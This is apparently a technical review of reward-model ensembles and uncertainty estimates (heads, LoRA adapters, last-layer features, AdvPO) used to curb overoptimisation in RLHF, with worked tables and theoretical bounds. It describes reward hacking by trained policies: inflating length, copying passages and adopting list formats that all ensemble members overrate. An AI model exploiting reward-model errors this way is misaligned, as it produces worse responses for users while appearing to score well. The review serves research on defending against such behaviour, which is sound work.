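The advice to start from a model already trained to predict preferences seems sound, and *RewardUQ* notes that most earlier work did not do this. But part of the advantage comes from data, since the Skywork models had already been trained on 26 million comparisons, about 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. Their higher win rates would also have raised the ranking score even without better uncertainty estimates. All the members built on a Skywork model inherit what it learned, including its mistakes, so their spread doesn't measure how training that model on different comparisons would have changed the rewards.

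The ranking of the methods also depends partly on the width of the intervals, which the researchers set with β = 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A larger β makes fewer predictions count as confident, so different values could change the ranking.

*RewardUQ* includes no ensemble of independently trained full-size reward models, whether pretrained separately or made by fine-tuning all the weights of several copies of one pretrained model. Its results can therefore be used to rank the low-compute methods against one another, but not to measure how much of a full ensemble's disagreement each method preserves.

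## Using reward uncertainty against overoptimisation

A reward model is mainly used to train a language model, called the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training changes the policy to raise the scores. The policy gradually moves towards responses unlike the human-compared ones used to train the reward model, and some of these get high scores only because the reward model scores them incorrectly. Beyond some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking. If the members of an ensemble of reward models give such responses different scores, the differences can be used to lower the reward for those responses.

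### Testing with a gold model

Researchers have to measure quality throughout training to detect a fall, and paying people to do this is expensive. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses a method introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model, the gold model, replaces the people. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a much smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels. The policy then trains against the proxy while the researchers track the scores from both models. Typically both scores rise at first, and then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

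The researchers plot these scores against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one, which measures how far the policy has moved. There are two common ways to move it. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 nats for 12,500 responses. The other way is reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, which changes the weights. It normally includes a KL penalty, so that the policy maximises

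reward − β ln[π(response)/π₀(response)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original policies give the response. This penalty discourages all movement, including movement towards better responses. An uncertainty penalty should discourage only movement towards responses that the reward model knows little about.

This test treats the gold model's scores as true quality, even where they are wrong. If the gold model and the proxy both score long answers too highly, for example, the test will not detect that the policy has become long-winded.

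### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose K members give a response the rewards r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄. The policy can train on any of three combinations:

- the mean, r̄;
- the minimum, the lowest of the K rewards;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − (λ/K) Σ (rₖ − r̄)².

The table applies them to two responses, A and B, with λ = 0.5. The last row shows the scores that B might get from three closely related members.

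| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| B, closely related members | 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

Suppose B is a bad response and only the third member gives it a low score. The mean still ranks B above A because the other two scores are so high. The minimum ranks A first, and so does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.16. With closely related members, every rule ranks B first. A and B then have the same variance, so even a very large λ doesn't change the ranking. The average score for B is 2.5 in both cases, so both ensembles overrate it equally, but the scores from closely related members give no warning of the error.

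The minimum also requires scores on a common scale. If one member's arbitrary constant puts it ten points below the others on every response to a prompt, the minimum is always that member's score and the other members have no effect. The constant doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses, because it shifts every response's mean equally. With the variance penalty, doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one reward model may not suit another. Some methods instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean.

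### Ensembles of fully fine-tuned models

Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model as reward models, varying only the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. In the main experiments, each reward model had 44 million weights, the policy had 1.4 billion and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the data, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

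With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy (the abstract gives a maximum of 70 per cent). No overoptimisation occurred with the minimum or the variance penalty at up to 12,500 responses per prompt. It occurred with the mean when the labels were noisy, as one would expect if a single member's large error can dominate the average.

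With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its quality suffered. The two conservative rules still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

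These members started from the same pretrained model, yet their disagreement was useful. Gleave and Irving had found disagreement only weakly related to error. The synthetic setting may partly explain the difference. Small reward models trained on randomly reversed labels probably make many errors that vary with the seed, which an ensemble is good at exposing. Real annotators also have consistent habits, which can lead every member to make the same error.

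### Members with separate pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that Gleave and Irving had suggested. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They then compared five-member ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ones whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. They used human preference data for summaries of Reddit posts and for a helpful assistant, and separate annotations for a task that rewarded factually consistent news summaries. For the preference tasks, they centred the rewards during training to remove the arbitrary constants.

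On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when picking the best of 16 new responses. On both preference tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different responses more than half the time. When one model picked a response, models with the same pretraining also overrated it, while models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement further.

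The next table shows the share of prompts on which the Reddit summary chosen by best-of-n sampling beat one from the original policy. The results use the largest reward models and the mean of their scores, and an even larger reward model judged the summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five members, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

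The ensemble with shared pretraining achieved only about two fifths of the improvement. The pattern was similar in reinforcement learning. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty across runs, the learned reward rose but the judge's score sometimes fell. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with shared pretraining, and with separate pretraining only when the members were the smallest size. On the factuality task, ensembles helped little and the two kinds hardly differed.

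The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses. Ensembles again did better than single models, but the PaLM 2 comparisons showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge had. For best-of-n sampling, they showed a significant advantage for separate pretraining on the summaries but not on the assistant task.

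Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that the choice of rule mattered little. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although the conservative rules did slightly better with small reward models on the Reddit summaries. This is consistent with pessimism being most useful when individual ensemble members are poor.

### Errors that every member shares

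Even separate pretraining did not stop some kinds of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the trained policies' outputs that the ensemble failed to prevent because all its members rewarded them:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers in the form of a list rose to about half, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data.
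- The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts.
- The news summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers.

The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. The lists are harder to explain, because people had shown no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout and epinets, because neither explicitly measures how far an input is from the training data.

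### Heads and adapters in policy training

Training a policy with a full ensemble means keeping K reward models in memory and running all of them on every response. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead put three linear heads on one shared backbone and used the lowest of their scores. They compared this with using three separate reward models. The policy and the reward models each had 1.3 billion weights, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and PPO ran for 15 epochs to give overoptimisation time to appear.

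With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. Using three heads largely prevented the fall, and over three seeds the gold scores followed a similar curve to the full ensemble's. The shared model trained for one epoch, compared with three for each separate model, so it needed about a ninth as many training passes as the full ensemble.

This is the most direct evidence that an ensemble with a shared backbone can replace a full one in policy training. The result is surprising because linear heads on the same features readily converge. Ahmed and colleagues trained the backbone along with the heads and stopped after one epoch, which may have left the heads further apart. The two ensembles matched in policy reward, but ensembles can produce equally good policies even if their members disagree by different amounts. The full ensemble's models also all started from the same fine-tuned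 language model, so it resembles the weaker of the two full ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

LoRA adapters give the members more freedom than heads do. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, nevertheless found that five ordinary adapters were too similar to give a satisfactory measure of uncertainty. They added a term that rewards differences between the adapters' Aₖ matrices. It stacks these matrices into one and maximises

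(sum of singular values) / (square root of the sum of squared entries)

Suppose each of two adapters has a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are at right angles, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 1.41. The term therefore pushes the adapters to use different feature directions.

As a policy moved away from its starting point, the spread of the ordinary adapters' scores rose early and then gave little indication of when the gold score would fall. The spread of the diverse adapters' scores rose more gradually. Training on the mean of the diverse adapters' scores still led to clear overoptimisation, but subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the mean eliminated it in the summarisation experiment.

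Zhai and colleagues' policies had higher gold scores on both summaries and question answering than policies trained on one fully fine-tuned reward model. They did not include a full ensemble, so the experiment does not show how much disagreement the adapters preserve. Another reason for caution is that the term pushes weights apart rather than predictions, which had no benefit in Steger and colleagues' image experiments. The reward loss also depends only on the members' average, so it does not penalise disagreement on familiar responses if the members' differences cancel. The calibration figures do not resolve these doubts, because ECE was close to 0.5 for every method, including the single model.

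*UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a different kind of reward model, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. This agrees with the earlier results on multiple-choice questions, where adapters were much more accurate than separate last layers.

### Uncertainty from one model's features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. If e is its list of last-layer features for a response, the uncertainty is

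u = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ + λI

The sum covers every response in the training pairs, and b sets the width of the interval. A response gets a higher uncertainty when its features are unlike those in the training data. One can compute the inverse of M before policy training, so each response needs little extra computation.

Unlike the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*, this method sums over single responses, so more data reduces the uncertainty about a feature that always equals 1. However, it also assigns low uncertainty to some directions that comparisons provide no information about, such as a feature that depends only on the prompt.

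The formula comes from a bound that assumes an infinitely wide network, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model with 7 billion weights and measured the gap between that model's scores and those of a 13-billion-weight gold model. As the gap grew, so did the feature-based uncertainty. The spread in scores among three 3-billion-weight reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and using five such models did not help. The plots also include three 7-billion-weight models, but Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage only over the smaller models, whose total size is closer to that of the single model.

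They then trained policies on human preference data, subtracting from the reward a penalty based on either the features or the small ensemble. Evaluators (GPT-4, with human labelling) preferred the policy trained with the feature-based penalty on 39.5 per cent of dialogue prompts and the other policy on 31 per cent. On summaries, the figures were 64 and 26 per cent. The comparison is fair for someone with a fixed amount of memory, but the 7-billion-weight model may have been a better reward model anyway, so the result does not isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

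The table shows what each of these methods faced in policy training.

| Method | Compared with | Full ensemble of equally large models? |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads (Ahmed and colleagues) | One model; three separate models | Yes |
| Five diverse adapters (Zhai and colleagues) | One fully fine-tuned model | No |
| Last-layer features (Zhang and colleagues) | One model; three smaller models; five adapters | Only as a measure of uncertainty, not in policy training |

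None of the three faced an ensemble with separate pretraining, which had the clearest advantage in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### The cost of too strong a penalty

An unfamiliar response can also be good. Suppose response C is worth 3.5, and the three members score it at 5.0, 4.0 and 1.5. The mean is correct, but the minimum is 1.5, so a policy that maximises the minimum would choose A, whose minimum is 1.9, and lose 1.5 points of quality. With the variance penalty, C ranks above A only if λ is below about 0.69, and the bad response B is rejected only if λ is above about 0.16. Any λ between these values gets both choices right, but in practice nobody knows these limits. If λ is very large, the reward hardly matters and the policy is trained mainly to produce responses on which the members agree.

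Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method's penalty can suppress good responses that lie only slightly outside the training data. Coste and colleagues also warn that taking the minimum can reduce performance.

Part of the problem is that these rules are pessimistic about each response separately. Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and one ensemble member scores its answers at 3 and 1 while the other scores them at 1 and 3. The minimum gives each answer 1, so the policy averages 1 and ranks below a second policy whose answers all score 1.5 with both members. Yet each member gives the first policy a higher average, 2 rather than 1.5. The ranking reverses because the minimum combines the lowest scores from different members, which produces a reward function that matches neither member's.

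Zhang and colleagues avoid this with AdvPO, which searches the confidence region for the single set of last-layer weights that gives the policy the lowest average reward, and trains the policy to do well under those weights. It also subtracts the reward that the same weights give to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. This cancels any constant in the reward and requires the policy to beat the references rather than merely avoid uncertain responses.

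AdvPO is provably less conservative than penalising each response for its uncertainty. In the paper that introduced it, evaluators preferred AdvPO to a per-response penalty using the same feature-based uncertainty, by 36 to 24.5 per cent on dialogue and 67 to 30 per cent on summaries. The reference responses account for much of the gain on summaries, since AdvPO also beat a version without them by 74 to 17 per cent. On dialogue, AdvPO beat a five-member LoRA ensemble by a wider margin than it beat the per-response penalty, but the two methods differed in both the uncertainty estimate and the training objective, so this is weak evidence against LoRA ensembles.

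### What averaging can and cannot remove

Two papers from 2026 offer a theoretical account of these results. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) studied the policy that exactly maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. This policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the odds of that response relative to a correctly scored one are multiplied by e^(1/β). This factor grows as the KL penalty weakens, from about 2.7 when β = 1 to about 148 when β = 0.2.

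The loss in true reward is at most a constant, which depends on β, times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original policy's responses. If the K members of an ensemble have independent errors with mean zero, averaging their rewards reduces the root-mean-square error in proportion to 1/√K. The bound on the loss shrinks at the same rate, so quadrupling the number of members halves it.

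The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the members are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is the true reward. The assumption about the mean is the hardest to satisfy. Five fine-tuning runs on the same data may be independent given the data and the pretrained model, but the mean of their distribution includes any systematic errors that come from that data and model. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to this mean, but not necessarily to the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

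*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) divides the ensemble members' errors on a response into a part they share and a part individual to each member. As in the earlier formulas for training runs, averaging shrinks only the individual parts. Disagreement between members does not detect the shared part.

They also proved that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal the error that all members share. For example, three members might each give a response a score of 8 because it is worth 8, or because it is worth 5 and they all overrate it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgment or a program that checks the answer.

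The error that ensemble members share does more harm when best-of-n sampling searches through more responses. Suppose the members' errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and v is the corresponding bound on the variance of their average. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, best-of-n sampling then overrates its chosen response by at most √(2v ln n) in expectation. Going from 16 responses to 256 doubles ln n and raises this limit by about 41 per cent. Adding members lowers v, but not below the contribution of the shared error.

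The policy-training experiments above used reward models with at most 7 billion weights, from model families released by 2023, so applying their results to today's much larger models is an extrapolation. Afrin and Shihab ran a newer but also small test. A 360-million-weight language model wrote 32 answers to each grade-school maths problem, and they used five reward models to choose among them. Exact matching shows which answers are right. They held back 120 problems for the final comparison.

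| Rule | Share of chosen answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

About 37 per cent of these problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule missed most of the correct answers available. No rule was reliably better than the mean. However, the language model solved only about 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, and with 120 problems a single answer changes the result by 0.8 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for the pessimistic rules. Averaged over all the possible panels, five members did 2.8 percentage points better than one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. In a separate comparison, Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four members reduced the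 error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones.
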